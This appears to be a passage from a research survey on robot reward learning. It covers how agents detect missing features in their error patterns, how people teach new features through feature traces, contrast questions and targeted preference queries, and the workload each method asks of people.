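The more explanations someone tries for a model's errors, the more likely it is that one will fit by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, guard against this by comparing real properties of test questions with decoys, which they make by randomly reassigning a property's yes/no labels across the questions. For example, suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 8 of 200 decoys show a difference in error rates above some threshold. Chance alone would then produce about 10 × 8/200 = 0.4 findings among the real properties,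 or 7% of the six. They allow up to an estimated 10% of findings to be due to chance, then check on a separate set of questions that each difference has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

They first tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025, on 160 questions about linked tables. It got 65% of the questions with a long chain of lookups wrong but only 7.5% of the others. The method confirmed six patterns, five of them involving long chains. Neither the method nor standard statistical tests confirmed any patterns on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. The errors there may still have followed a pattern, because the method can miss real differences in samples of these sizes. In simulations, it detected a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time and needed a difference of at least 36 points to succeed about 80% of the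 time.

Another approach doesn't require choosing properties in advance. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models pass or fail them. With 2,664 tasks and 18 models, this method predicted failures with an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The groups can reflect a distinction that nobody has thought to annotate, but someone still has to work out what the tasks in a group have in common.

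Other recent methods create new tests. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask questions about images that vision-language models answer incorrectly. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) searches for the paragraphs that produce the highest average error within a fixed budget. That goal has the weakness Bansal and Weld identified, because many errors of one kind can score as well as a varied set. *ProbeLLM* (2026) instead uses a tree search to find recurring types of failure rather than isolated cases. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) searches existing labelled data and also looks for new failures. After each round, a teacher model groups the new failures and updates a list of distinct weaknesses.

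People still find such weaknesses by hand. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) contains 235 hand-picked questions that are easy for humans but hard for current models. Among the 38 models tested, the best closed models led the best open ones by about 10% in accuracy.

Automated searches need a reliable way to judge what counts as an error. In 630 records of attacks on AI agents, Saban found that success rates from language-model judges differed from those in real execution by 73 to 100 percentage points. Confirming an error also does not identify its cause. If a vision-language model miscounts the objects in a photo, its image encoder may have discarded information needed to count them, or the language model may have failed to use that information. Only the first case would be a missing feature. One way to check for it is to look for pairs of visibly different images that the encoder represents almost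 identically.

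## Teaching a new feature by guiding the agent through examples

Once an agent detects that it lacks a feature, someone has to supply it. An engineer could write a formula for the distance to a laptop, but most people who live or work with a robot could not. They could score individual situations from 0 to 1, but the robot would need many scores, and people are unreliable at putting numbers on what they care about. They could also demonstrate the whole task, but a demonstration of moving a cup around a laptop has other possible explanations, such as a preference for curved paths.

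In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the person instead guides the robot from a situation where the feature is strong to one where it is weak or absent, so that it steadily decreases. The recorded sequence of states is called a feature trace. The person doesn't have to give any numbers, because the order of the states shows which ones have more of the feature. Bobu and colleagues later extended the method to robots that start with no features.

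### From an unexplained push to a new weight

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop. It has features for the cup's tilt and its height above the table, but none for the laptop. A person pushes the arm sideways, and the robot does the following:

1. It estimates its situational confidence β from the push. If β is below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), it pauses and asks for feature traces.
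2. The person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights, since ten copies of one trace would teach the robot no more than one.
3. The robot trains a small neural network to compute the new feature from its raw state, which here consists of the positions of its joints and of the objects around it.
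4. It adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero.
5. It goes back to the original push and uses it to set the weight.
6. It plans a new path and carries on from where it stopped.

The fifth step uses the ordinary update for pushes described earlier, in which a higher weight means a higher cost. Suppose the new feature sums to 6 along the planned path and 2 along the path bent by the push. With a step size α of 0.5, the weight rises from 0 to 0 − 0.5 × (2 − 6) = 2, so the robot now avoids passing over the laptop. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which after a lesson is the new one, so the same push can't also teach it a false preference about height. The robot could instead set the weight from demonstrations or comparisons.

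### Turning traces into a feature

The network outputs a value φ(s) for each state s. Bobu and colleagues model the probability that s has more of the feature than s′ as

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

This is the Boltzmann model applied to feature values instead of rewards, so it tolerates an occasional wobble in the wrong direction. The ordering loss covers every pair of states in which s came before s′ in the same trace:

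L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′).

If the network gives the earlier state a value of 2 and the later one a value of 0, the probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the values are reversed, the pair adds 2.13.

The ordering loss never compares states from different traces. The network could satisfy it with one trace that falls from 5 to 4 and another that falls from 1 to 0, even though both start directly above the laptop. A second loss therefore pairs the start of each trace with the starts of the others, and does the same for the ends:

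L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

Each pair contributes a minimum of 1.39 when the two values are equal, and 2.25 when they differ by 2. Training minimises L_ord + λL_equiv, where λ weights the second loss.

A few traces produce a lot of training data. The traces in the 2022 experiments had 31 states on average (*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* gives 39). A trace of 31 states contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces contain 4,650. The ten starts and ten ends form 45 pairs each, for a total of 90 equivalence pairs. To keep the ordered pairs from outweighing these, the researchers include each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10, which gives the 90 pairs a combined weight of 4,500. The 4,650 ordered pairs provide much less information than 4,650 separate answers from a person would, because they all come from ten movements and neighbouring states are nearly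 identical.

By default, the method treats every trace as running from the feature's highest value to its lowest. But if someone dislikes a cup passing over either of two objects and minds somewhat less when it passes between them, a trace that starts between the objects starts below the highest value. The person can then state the start value v₀ and end value vₙ as percentages of the feature's range R. Before comparing starts, the program adds (1 − v₀) × R to the network's value for that start. If R = 1 and v₀ = 70%, it adds 0.3, so a network value of 0.7 for this start matches a value of 1 for a full-strength start. Before comparing ends, the program subtracts vₙ × R from the network's value for that end.

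### How well people can teach features

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a real seven-joint arm:

| Feature | What it measures | Traces collected |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | 20 |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | 20 |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to a laptop, up to 30 cm | 20 |
| Moved laptop | The same, tested with the laptop in a new place | 40 |
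| Personal space | Closeness to a person, reaching three times as far in front of them as to the side | 20 |
| Between objects | Closeness to two objects and, less strongly, to the line between them | 40 |

An expert who knew how the algorithm worked provided the traces. The researchers trained networks on random subsets of them and compared each learned feature with the true formula in 10,000 states spread across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features, but the more complex features needed more. With additional traces, errors generally fell and depended less on which traces were used. For the most complex feature, the network learned where the two objects were but missed the finer shape of the region between them.

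To test whether non-experts could do this, the researchers recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30, 11 of them men and all with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of handling a real one. After practising on another feature and seeing what they had done well or badly, each gave ten traces for the table, laptop and personal-space features.

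Features taught by the novice participants had much lower errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from features taught by an expert in the same simulator (p = 0.0964). With only 12 participants, the lack of a significant difference does not show that novices teach as well as experts, and the researchers expected novices to do somewhat worse. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found them hard to produce with a mouse.

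Another drawback of real arms is that a trace has to start where the feature is strongest, so the teacher must hold a cup over a laptop to teach the robot to avoid laptops, or put the arm in front of somebody's face to teach it about personal space. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) let the teacher move a virtual arm through a headset instead. They taught the same three features to a different model of arm, with 20 traces per feature from the headset and from the real robot. Networks trained on ten of these traces had similar errors either way. For the laptop feature, headset traces gave lower errors on average, partly because the headset displayed a translucent column above the laptop to show where to start. The researchers recorded all the traces themselves, so the study repeats the expert result on new hardware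 but does not test novices.

### Whether teaching features first improves the reward

A robot could instead use a neural network to learn the whole reward from demonstrations, without being taught the missing feature separately. Bobu and colleagues used such a network as their baseline. In the first set of tests, the true reward gave equal weight to one feature the robot knew and one it lacked. It gave no weight to a third feature, the cup's tilt, which the robot also knew and had to learn to ignore. The baseline received both the raw state and the known features. It also received more data, because it got as many demonstrations as the other method got traces, and the demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 states each.

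In the second set, the robot began with no features and the true reward depended on one, two or three of them. For the hardest task, the feature-based method used 30 traces and three demonstrations, about 1,120 states in all. The baseline used 30 demonstrations, or about 1,920 states. The table compares how close the learned rewards came to the true one:

| Who taught the features | One feature missing | Every feature taught from scratch |
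|---|---|---|
| Expert on the real arm | Features first closer (p < 0.0001) | Features first closer (p < 0.0001) |
| Novices in the simulator | Features first closer (p < 0.0001) | No significant difference |

When one feature was missing, features taught by an expert gave a more accurate reward than the baseline at every amount of data, and the baseline did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. With the taught features, the robot also planned better paths, as measured by the true reward (p = 0.0001).

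When the robot learned everything from scratch, its paths were not significantly better overall than the baseline's, even with an expert's features. The simplest task depended only on height above the table, which the baseline could learn well. The researchers repeated the test without that task and found a significant advantage (F(1, 397) = 5.75). They report p = 0.0097, although this F value and its degrees of freedom give about 0.017. The result is also weaker evidence because they chose this test after seeing the first results.

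The novices' results probably differ between the two settings because different amounts of the reward depended on their lessons. With one feature missing, half of the reward came from an engineer's exact formula. When the features were taught from scratch, the whole reward relied on novice lessons, and the errors in several noisy features combined. The comparison also favored the baseline, which learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But an expert also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights on the novices' features, so no novice taught a complete reward, and the study can't show whether one could.

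*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) used a different method, and its results also support learning features before the reward. It compared a reward model built on features learned beforehand from human data with one that learned features and reward together from each user's preferences. The first model was more accurate for visual data (0.973 against 0.938), sound (0.940 against 0.902) and movement (0.971 against 0.569). The paper attributes the large gap for movement to overfitting on each user's small set of preferences.

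### When a trace has more than one explanation

When a hand moves away from a laptop, the elbow moves too, and the hand may also get closer to the edge of the table. A network trained on only a few traces can fit any of these changes. The full description of the arm had 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and networks trained on it often learned coincidental patterns. Bobu and colleagues cut the description to 27 numbers for positions and nine for the hand's orientation. Training on all 36 still gave poor results for the moved-laptop and personal-space features, so in the main experiments each network received only the positions or only the orientation, whichever suited the feature.

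The researchers also tried to automate the choice of input. Their program trained one network on each kind of input using half of the traces, then kept the kind that better predicted the other half. It chose correctly about 85% of the time, but its mistakes made the results more variable. For the feature involving two objects, the network recovered the finer shape once the researchers cut its input to the nine coordinates of the hand and the objects. So few traces are enough partly because someone already knows which measurements are relevant. A robot could ask the person whether the lesson is about position or orientation, which would be easier than asking for many more traces.

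Nearby objects cause a similar ambiguity. If a cup stands next to the laptop, a trace that leads away from one also leads away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found that every network they trained on such traces learned to avoid the area around both objects. They instead have the robot repeat the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. If moving only the laptop makes it acceptable, the cup cannot have been the problem.

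This worked with a network that receives the position of each object relative to the robot's hand. For such a network, moving the laptop 10 cm to the left is the same as moving the hand 10 cm to the right, so it can learn from both kinds of trace. The original network, which receives absolute positions, did not connect the feature with the laptop. Two networks that infer the relations between objects learned to avoid too wide an area. Recording ordinary traces with the laptop in several places, as Bobu and colleagues did for the moved-laptop feature, might also separate the two objects.

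### What the raw state has to contain

A feature trace can teach the robot to use information it already has, but it can't add information to the raw state. Ngui and colleagues tested the case of a person who minds a cup passing over the laptop only if the cup is open. The original network receives positions but nothing about lids, so it couldn't distinguish open cups from closed ones and learned the same feature for both. Networks that also received a marker for open cups could learn the difference. The two that work out relations for themselves had almost no error when the cup was closed. Besides the marker, they needed "no preference" traces with a closed cup, in which every state should have the same value. Someone had to add the marker to the input by hand, and the researchers made all the traces themselves.

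The failure also might not be obvious during a lesson. If a car's sensors never register ambulances, a network trained on traces about ambulances could still fit those traces using whatever else changed in them, such as the car's speed or position on the road.

Camera images and other detailed sensor data often contain the missing information, but a network can't extract it from only ten traces. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with a simulator that provides the exact position and size of every object. A first network uses these measurements to learn a concept such as "near" or "upright" from a teacher's yes-or-no labels. It then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, and a second network learns the concept from those labels and simulated depth-camera data of the same scenes.

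With 500 labels from the teacher, which would take a person about ten minutes to give, the second network was right at least 80% of the time for most of the nine concepts. A network trained directly on the camera data with the same number of labels did no better than chance on the six concepts that depended on an object's shape. However, the teacher was a program, and the researchers caution that real people's mistakes may be less random than the simulated errors. The approach also needs a simulator that includes whatever the person cares about.

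### Features that are hard to trace

Bobu and colleagues say that some features, such as comfort, are too abstract for a person to know how to trace. They also expect people to find it cumbersome to teach features that change abruptly, such as a rule that a cup must never tilt beyond a certain angle. Every state on the permitted side of the limit is equally acceptable, but the ordering loss trains the network to give earlier states higher values than later ones. The network would tend to learn a gradual slope instead of a sharp limit.

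A feature's importance can also depend on context. For example, distance from a stove hardly matters when the stove is off. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) train a network to adjust an existing feature to its context. They use much the same pairwise loss, but the person compares two separate states and chooses the one that better respects the feature, or calls them equal. Twelve participants used this method to teach a simulated robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove, with 100 comparisons for each. The participants rated the adjusted features as closer to their preferences than the originals, and the improvement levelled off between 50 and 100 comparisons.

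Six of the 12 had broadly similar views on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six described five different views. A designer who programmed the most common preference would have satisfied only half of them. But the comparisons did not always cover the important situations. In simulations with continuously varying heat, the network failed to learn that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. The researchers suggest that something like feature traces could provide denser data within a single context.

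Participants in the feature-trace study also had an advantage that ordinary users would lack, because the researchers told them which feature to teach and showed them a three-dimensional picture of it. Somebody who has just pushed a robot away from a laptop probably knows what bothered them, but the study did not test whether people can identify the missing feature themselves. *SIRL* (2023) avoids having to name a feature by asking people which two of three trajectories are most alike. It then learns a set of features in which similar trajectories are close together. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* instead uses a language model to turn the person's words into code for the feature.

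### Deciding whether to keep a learned feature

The robot in these experiments adds whatever feature it learns, even if the teaching went badly. Bobu and colleagues propose recalculating β with the new feature included, to check whether the robot can now explain the person's input. A wrong feature could pass this test if the robot only checks the original push. If the network has learned distance from the edge of the table instead of distance from the laptop, the learned feature would still explain a push that changed both distances. A later push with the laptop somewhere else would be a better test.

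They also suggest showing the person the learned feature, or examples of the behaviour it produces, and letting them decide whether to accept it. The teacher's confidence may also help, since participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001).

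## Choosing the question that reveals the missing distinction

Before a person can teach a robot a missing feature by guiding it through examples, someone has to identify that feature. The robot can ask a person, but many kinds of question don't allow an answer that names a new feature.

### What an answer can contain

Suppose a robot describes the way it carries a cup by three features: the cup's tilt, its height above the table and its distance from the nearest person. Trajectory A passes half a metre to the side of a laptop, and trajectory B passes directly over it. All three features have the same totals along both, so the trajectories look identical to the robot, but a person accepts A and rejects B. The robot can replay both and ask about them in several ways:

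| Question | Likely answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Is A acceptable? Is B? | Yes to A, no to B | That a feature is missing, if the person is reliable |
| Which do you prefer? | A | Little, unless the person chooses A every time |
| Which made the difference: tilt, height or distance from people? | A guess, or "I don't know" | Nothing, or something false |
| Can you demonstrate the task again, paying attention to height? | A demonstration with carefully controlled height | How much height matters |
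| What separates A from B? | "B goes over the laptop" | The missing feature |

A single choice between two trajectories is weak evidence of a missing feature, because a person with no preference would also have to pick one. If they chose at random, they would pick the same trajectory in all ten of ten showings only about 0.2% of the time, so a consistent choice suggests that a feature is missing, but it doesn't identify the feature.

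A robot that selects its own questions may never ask about this pair. One common method picks the question whose answer should most reduce the robot's uncertainty about its reward weights. The expected reduction is zero for A and B because neither answer can change the robot's beliefs. The pair has to come from another source, such as contradictory labels or a search for recordings that differ even though their features match.

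Asking for a reason helps reveal a missing feature only if the person can answer freely. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) follows each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. In simulated driving with seven features, the extra answers produced a significantly more accurate reward than comparisons alone. But the person has to choose from the features the robot already uses. The robot's model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. For a look-alike pair, every listed feature contributes nothing, so the model predicts a random pick. If people may say "I don't know", the model predicts that answer, so the robot doesn't detect a problem. Adding an option for "something not on this list" would reveal that a feature is missing.

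### Asking what separates two cases

*Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning method built around open answers of this kind. In each round, the learner predicts a new item's category and cites a similar item it has seen before. If the prediction is wrong, a teacher gives the right category and a feature that separates the two items. For example, the learner might call a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. The feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, so it can be valid even though some mammals live in water too.

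The learner turns these answers into a list of rules. If an item fits no rule, the learner predicts the category of the first item it saw. If that prediction is wrong, it adds a rule with the named feature as its only condition. If an item fits a rule but belongs to another category, the learner changes that rule to exclude items with the named feature.

To bound the number of mistakes, Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the items fall into m groups, each with a single category. For any two groups with different categories, some yes-or-no feature must be true throughout one and false throughout the other, and the teacher must always name such a feature. Each group then gets at most one rule. A rule starts with one condition and gains at most one more for each of the other m − 1 groups, so it has at most m conditions. Since there are at most m rules and every mistake adds exactly one condition,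 the learner makes at most m² mistakes.

With ten groups (m = 10), the limit is 100 mistakes. In the worst case, the algorithm makes at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2, or 36. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit falls to km. None of these limits depends on how many features exist, so nobody has to shortlist candidates beforehand.

The researchers illustrated the method with 101 animals, 21 features and seven categories. The learner made 14 mistakes in the run they report. The "teacher" named a random feature that differed between the two animals, and no person took part.

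*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an extreme example of how much naming a feature can help a learner. Each item is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and its label is the digit at one particular position, which the learner must discover. If the learner receives only labels, an adversary can choose the items so that every prediction is wrong, no matter how many the learner makes. With a teacher who names features, the learner makes at most one mistake. It predicts 0, citing an item that consists entirely of zeros, until that prediction is wrong. The teacher then names the position that decides the label, and the learner predicts correctly from then on.

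This depends on the teacher naming the right difference. The new item differs from the all-zero item at every position where it has a one, and naming the wrong position would be truthful but useless. Similarly, in the cup example, if the robot's elbow was also slightly higher in B, the person could mention the elbow even though it had nothing to do with their judgement.

A teacher's wrong answers can cause a learner to make many more mistakes. If a learner makes at most d mistakes when the teacher is always right, Bar Oz and colleagues' method makes at most (k + 1)d + k when the teacher errs in up to k rounds. The method restarts whenever it has made more than d mistakes since it last started, because that proves at least one answer was wrong. With d = 10 and k = 5, the limit rises from 10 to 65. They prove that no method can do much better on every problem, though lower limits are possible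 on some problems. For items in m groups, they cite a limit proportional to m² + mk. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) had already shown that the limits need not depend on the number of features, even when the teacher is imperfect.

All these results assume that the learner can check a named feature on every later item. A car whose sensors don't detect ambulances could receive the right answer and still be unable to use it.

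### Comparing three items at a time

Discriminative feature feedback starts from a mistake, whereas Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, look for features before anyone has judged anything. They show people three items and ask for a feature that two share and the third lacks. In the cup example, a robot could add a trajectory C that also crosses the laptop, and a person might answer that B and C go over the laptop.

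Asking about items one at a time works poorly. Zou and colleagues had ten people tag ten sign language videos, all showing the same bearded man in a grey sweatshirt. The 33 tags mostly described his hair, his clothes or the fact that he was gesturing, and every tag fitted all ten videos equally well.

Random triples are better, but people keep giving the same obvious answers. For the sign-language videos, 60% of answers distinguished one-handed from two-handed signs. The adaptive method therefore asks people to label every item for each new feature, and stops showing triples in which a known feature is present in exactly two items. Once it has the features "male" and "female", for example, it shows three men or three women. The questions move towards items that the known features cannot separate.

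The adaptive method can need far fewer questions than a method that fixes its triples in advance. Suppose the features form a tree in which every branch splits in two, as "natural" might split into "plant" and "animal". The adaptive method finds all M features with M questions. The fixed method needs at least M²/12 questions for an even chance of finding them all, or at least M³/24 if people always name the broadest feature that fits. For 50 features, the adaptive method needs 50 questions, while the fixed method needs at least about 208 in the first case and 5,208 in the second.

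Suppose the features are independent and each is present in half of the items. A random triple has a 3/8 chance of containing exactly two items with a given feature, so the adaptive method needs at most 8/3 questions per feature on average. If everyone names the most noticeable feature that fits, the least noticeable one comes up only when no other fits. With M features, random triples then need at least 1.6^(M − 1) questions on average. For 20 features, the adaptive method needs at most about 53 questions on average, while random triples need at least about 7,600. These figures assume an unlimited supply of items and leave out the work of labelling them. With too few items, a subtle feature may never be the only possible answer to a triple.

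Zou and colleagues tested the method with online workers on three sets of 100 items, asking 35 questions in each run. They counted only features that put at least 10% of the items on each side of the split and differed from each other on at least 10% of items.

| Method | Sign-language videos | Faces | Ties, tiles and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive triples | 24.5 | 25.3 | 19 |
| Random triples | 12.5 | 18.7 | 14 |
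| Adaptive pairs | 11.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Tagging one item at a time | 9 | 13 | 12 |

Adaptive triples had the best average on every set, though each average covers very few runs. Adaptive pairs ran out of questions because a few good features were enough to tell every pair apart. Triples cannot find every feature, since some emerge reliably only from comparisons of larger groups.

The answers also reflect what people notice, which may not be what they care about. To find a feature that affects people's judgements, a robot could limit the triples to items that look alike to it but that people have judged differently.

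### Expert advice that introduces unknown variables

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) builds the contrast question into trial-and-error learning. The agent starts without some of the variables that describe its situation and without some of its possible actions. An expert watches and, if the agent does badly enough, tells it that another action would have been better in the last step.

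The expert gives advice for the full situation, but the agent applies it to every situation that fits its own description. Suppose the expert recommends fetching an umbrella on one occasion and going straight out on another, and the two occasions look the same to the agent. The advice then conflicts, so the agent asks which variable had different values. The expert might answer that it was raining the first time. Similarly, if states that look the same to the agent give different rewards, it can ask for another variable that the reward depends on.

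Innes and Lascarides prove that if two states look the same to the agent but require different actions, either the agent's average loss settles within the expert's tolerance or the expert eventually reveals a new variable. The agent's long-run loss therefore falls within that tolerance, no matter how few variables it started with. *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) gives a similar guarantee for decision networks, which represent how choices and other variables affect outcomes.

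The guarantee requires an expert who understands the whole problem, always cooperates and never makes mistakes. The agent must also be able to observe a variable as soon as the expert mentions it, and every variable must affect the best action somewhere. In real situations, many differences are irrelevant, and because the agent asks only which variable differs, a truthful expert could answer with the colour of a customer's shirt. Asking which difference explains the expert's advice would be safer.

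The agent's old records contain no values for a newly discovered variable, so it discards the old counts. It keeps the conclusions it drew from them as its starting beliefs and reserves some probability for models in which the new variable matters. In a simulated coffee errand with six variables and four actions, the agent began with one variable and one action and learned the best policy. It learned faster than a version that started from scratch after every discovery. It also learned optimal behaviour in a factory task with 774,144 combinations of state and action.

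A more tolerant expert usually never mentioned the umbrella in the coffee errand, because fetching it added little reward. The omission did little harm there, but an expert that tolerates small average losses could also fail to mention the ambulance present in 1% of streets that otherwise look alike.

### Letting a language model name the difference

A language model can stand in for the expert. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, describe a method called ALGAE, in which a robot repeats these steps:

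1. It learns reward weights for its current features from a person's demonstrations and plans the best trajectory under that reward.
2. It gives the language model the demonstration as a correct example and its own trajectory as an incorrect one, with a description of the task and a list of the known features.
3. The model proposes one new feature to explain the difference and writes code to compute it.
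4. The robot adds the feature and learns the weights again. It stops when its trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

If a robot has no feature for a laptop, its trajectory may cross the laptop while the person's goes around it. The model can then propose distance to the laptop as the missing feature, without an explanation from the person.

Peng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. In the simulated-arm experiments below, they moved the relevant object after training and scored the robot's new trajectory from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best). They compared ALGAE with a language model that proposed all the features at once, a language model that also set the weights, and a reward learned directly from the raw state.

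| Missing feature | ALGAE | All features at once | Features and weights | Raw state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

ALGAE had a large lead for the laptop and essentially none for the person. Without the contrast between trajectories, the language model tended to propose many irrelevant features.

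The simulated scene listed only a laptop and a person, so there were few objects to choose from. ALGAE's lead over the language model that also set the weights was larger on a real four-legged robot with an arm, in a room with distracting objects, than in simulation.

The language model proposes what people usually care about, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if this matches what the person wants. The code can use only measurements in the robot's raw state. In the simulations, the program decided when to stop by comparing trajectories on the true features, which a robot missing one of those features could not do.

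### Asking about features that people may have neglected

Merker and colleagues' two methods from 2026 address underspecified features, not missing ones, because both rely on a complete list of candidates.

The May 2026 method uses the variation between demonstrations. Merker and colleagues reason that people keep a feature fairly constant when they are attending to it, so they either neglected a widely varying feature or don't care about it. The robot computes the variance σᵢ² of each feature i across the demonstrations. What counts as a large variance depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who pursue some features and ignore others. For each feature, they fit one chi-squared distribution to the variances from demonstrators who pursued it and another to the variances from those who ignored it.

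The robot then considers every possible set H of neglected features and picks the most probable:

P(H | variances) ∝ P(H) × ∏ᵢ P(σᵢ² | i is neglected or pursued, according to H).

For example, suppose people who neglect laptop distance are six times as likely to produce the observed variance in that feature as people who pursue it. If neglect and pursuit were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is now 6/7, or about 86%. Irrelevant features also vary widely, so a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task.

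The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that account for it. When learning from these, it assigns a high β to the named feature and a low β to the others. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

In the earlier cup example, the robot has no laptop feature whose variance it could measure. If the person's detours around the laptop also changed the cup's distance from people, the robot might ask about people instead.

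In simulation, a seven-joint arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, followed by up to five targeted ones. When one feature was neglected, the method recovered the reward better than asking about random features did. When two were neglected, the method's advantage depended on which two. Neglecting height above the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good on the other three features could also be good on height.

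Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it by hand. Each person tried three versions. Before the new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the trajectory it would currently follow, or named the neglected feature.

| Measure | No guidance | Trajectory shown | Feature named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward (on a 0–1 scale) | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Reported workload | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
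| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the differences in reward were significant (p < 0.001), and they depended on using separate β values. Without separate values, the reward got worse even when the robot had named the feature (−0.017). When all three versions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. But using separate β values is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on.

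The robot always named the right feature by design, so the study did not test the variance method's diagnoses on real people's demonstrations. Although participants knew all four objectives from the start, those who saw only the robot's trajectory often misidentified the neglected feature. Open contrast questions may have the same problem, since they also rely on people to work out what is wrong.

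### Targeted preference questions

Asking for new demonstrations gives more work to someone who has already struggled to show everything at once. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues replaced them with choices between two trajectories. The robot uses the same diagnosis to revise its belief about the reward weights before it asks any questions. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the questions with the most expected information compare trajectories that differ in those features. The robot can also name the neglected features and ask the person to focus on them.

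Across 20 simulated setups, the edited belief improved the reward by 13.0% over standard preference learning after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. If the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded useful knowledge and started from a worse position.

Naming the feature had mixed effects in simulation. When one feature was neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers taught the robot about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the uncertainty falls, but have not tested this.

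In a study with 12 people, the robot asked ten questions about each of two tasks, with or without the edited belief and with or without naming the feature. Editing the belief and naming the feature each significantly improved the reward (p < 0.001 for each), and doing both helped more than the separate effects would predict. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload (p = 0.002 for each). Participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly, and some said they would rather balance all the objectives themselves. As in the May study, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

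Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of answering preference questions with that of the May participants who had given demonstrations after the robot named the feature. Physical demand was much lower for preference questions (3.8 vs. 31.7, p = 0.002). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 vs. 24.2), but the difference was not significant with 12 people in each group (p = 0.205).

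## Budgeting the questions and deciding when to stop

In Merker and colleagues' comparison, answering preference questions was less physically demanding than giving demonstrations, but it may not have required less attention. Excluding physical demand, the average workload was 20.1 for questions and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.658). The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of the effort a method requires from people. They have to notice that something is missing, find the situations where it matters, teach the feature, and check the repair.

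### What published experiments asked of people

The table lists what people, or programs standing in for them, supplied in each experiment. The units do not convert into one another.

| Job | Method | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Situational confidence (Bobu and colleagues) | 1 push per test, after calibration on earlier pushes |
| Noticing and locating | Contradictory feedback (Basich and colleagues) | 30 visits to a state before the robot can flag it |
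| Locating | Partitioned search (Lakkaraju and colleagues) | Labels for 20% of the inputs searched |
| Locating | Paid search for errors (Attenberg and colleagues) | About 4 submitted web pages per error |
| Naming features | Adaptive triples (Zou and colleagues) | 35 questions, plus labels on 100 items for each new feature |
| Teaching | Feature traces (Bobu and colleagues) | 10 traces per feature |
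| Teaching | Labels plus a simulator (Bobu and colleagues) | 500 yes-or-no labels per concept, or about 10 minutes |
| Teaching | Adjusting a feature to its context (Forsey-Smerek and colleagues) | 100 comparisons per feature |
| Weighting a known feature | Targeted demonstrations (Merker and colleagues) | 10 demonstrations, then up to 5 targeted ones |
| Weighting a known feature | Targeted questions (Merker and colleagues) | 10 preference questions per task |

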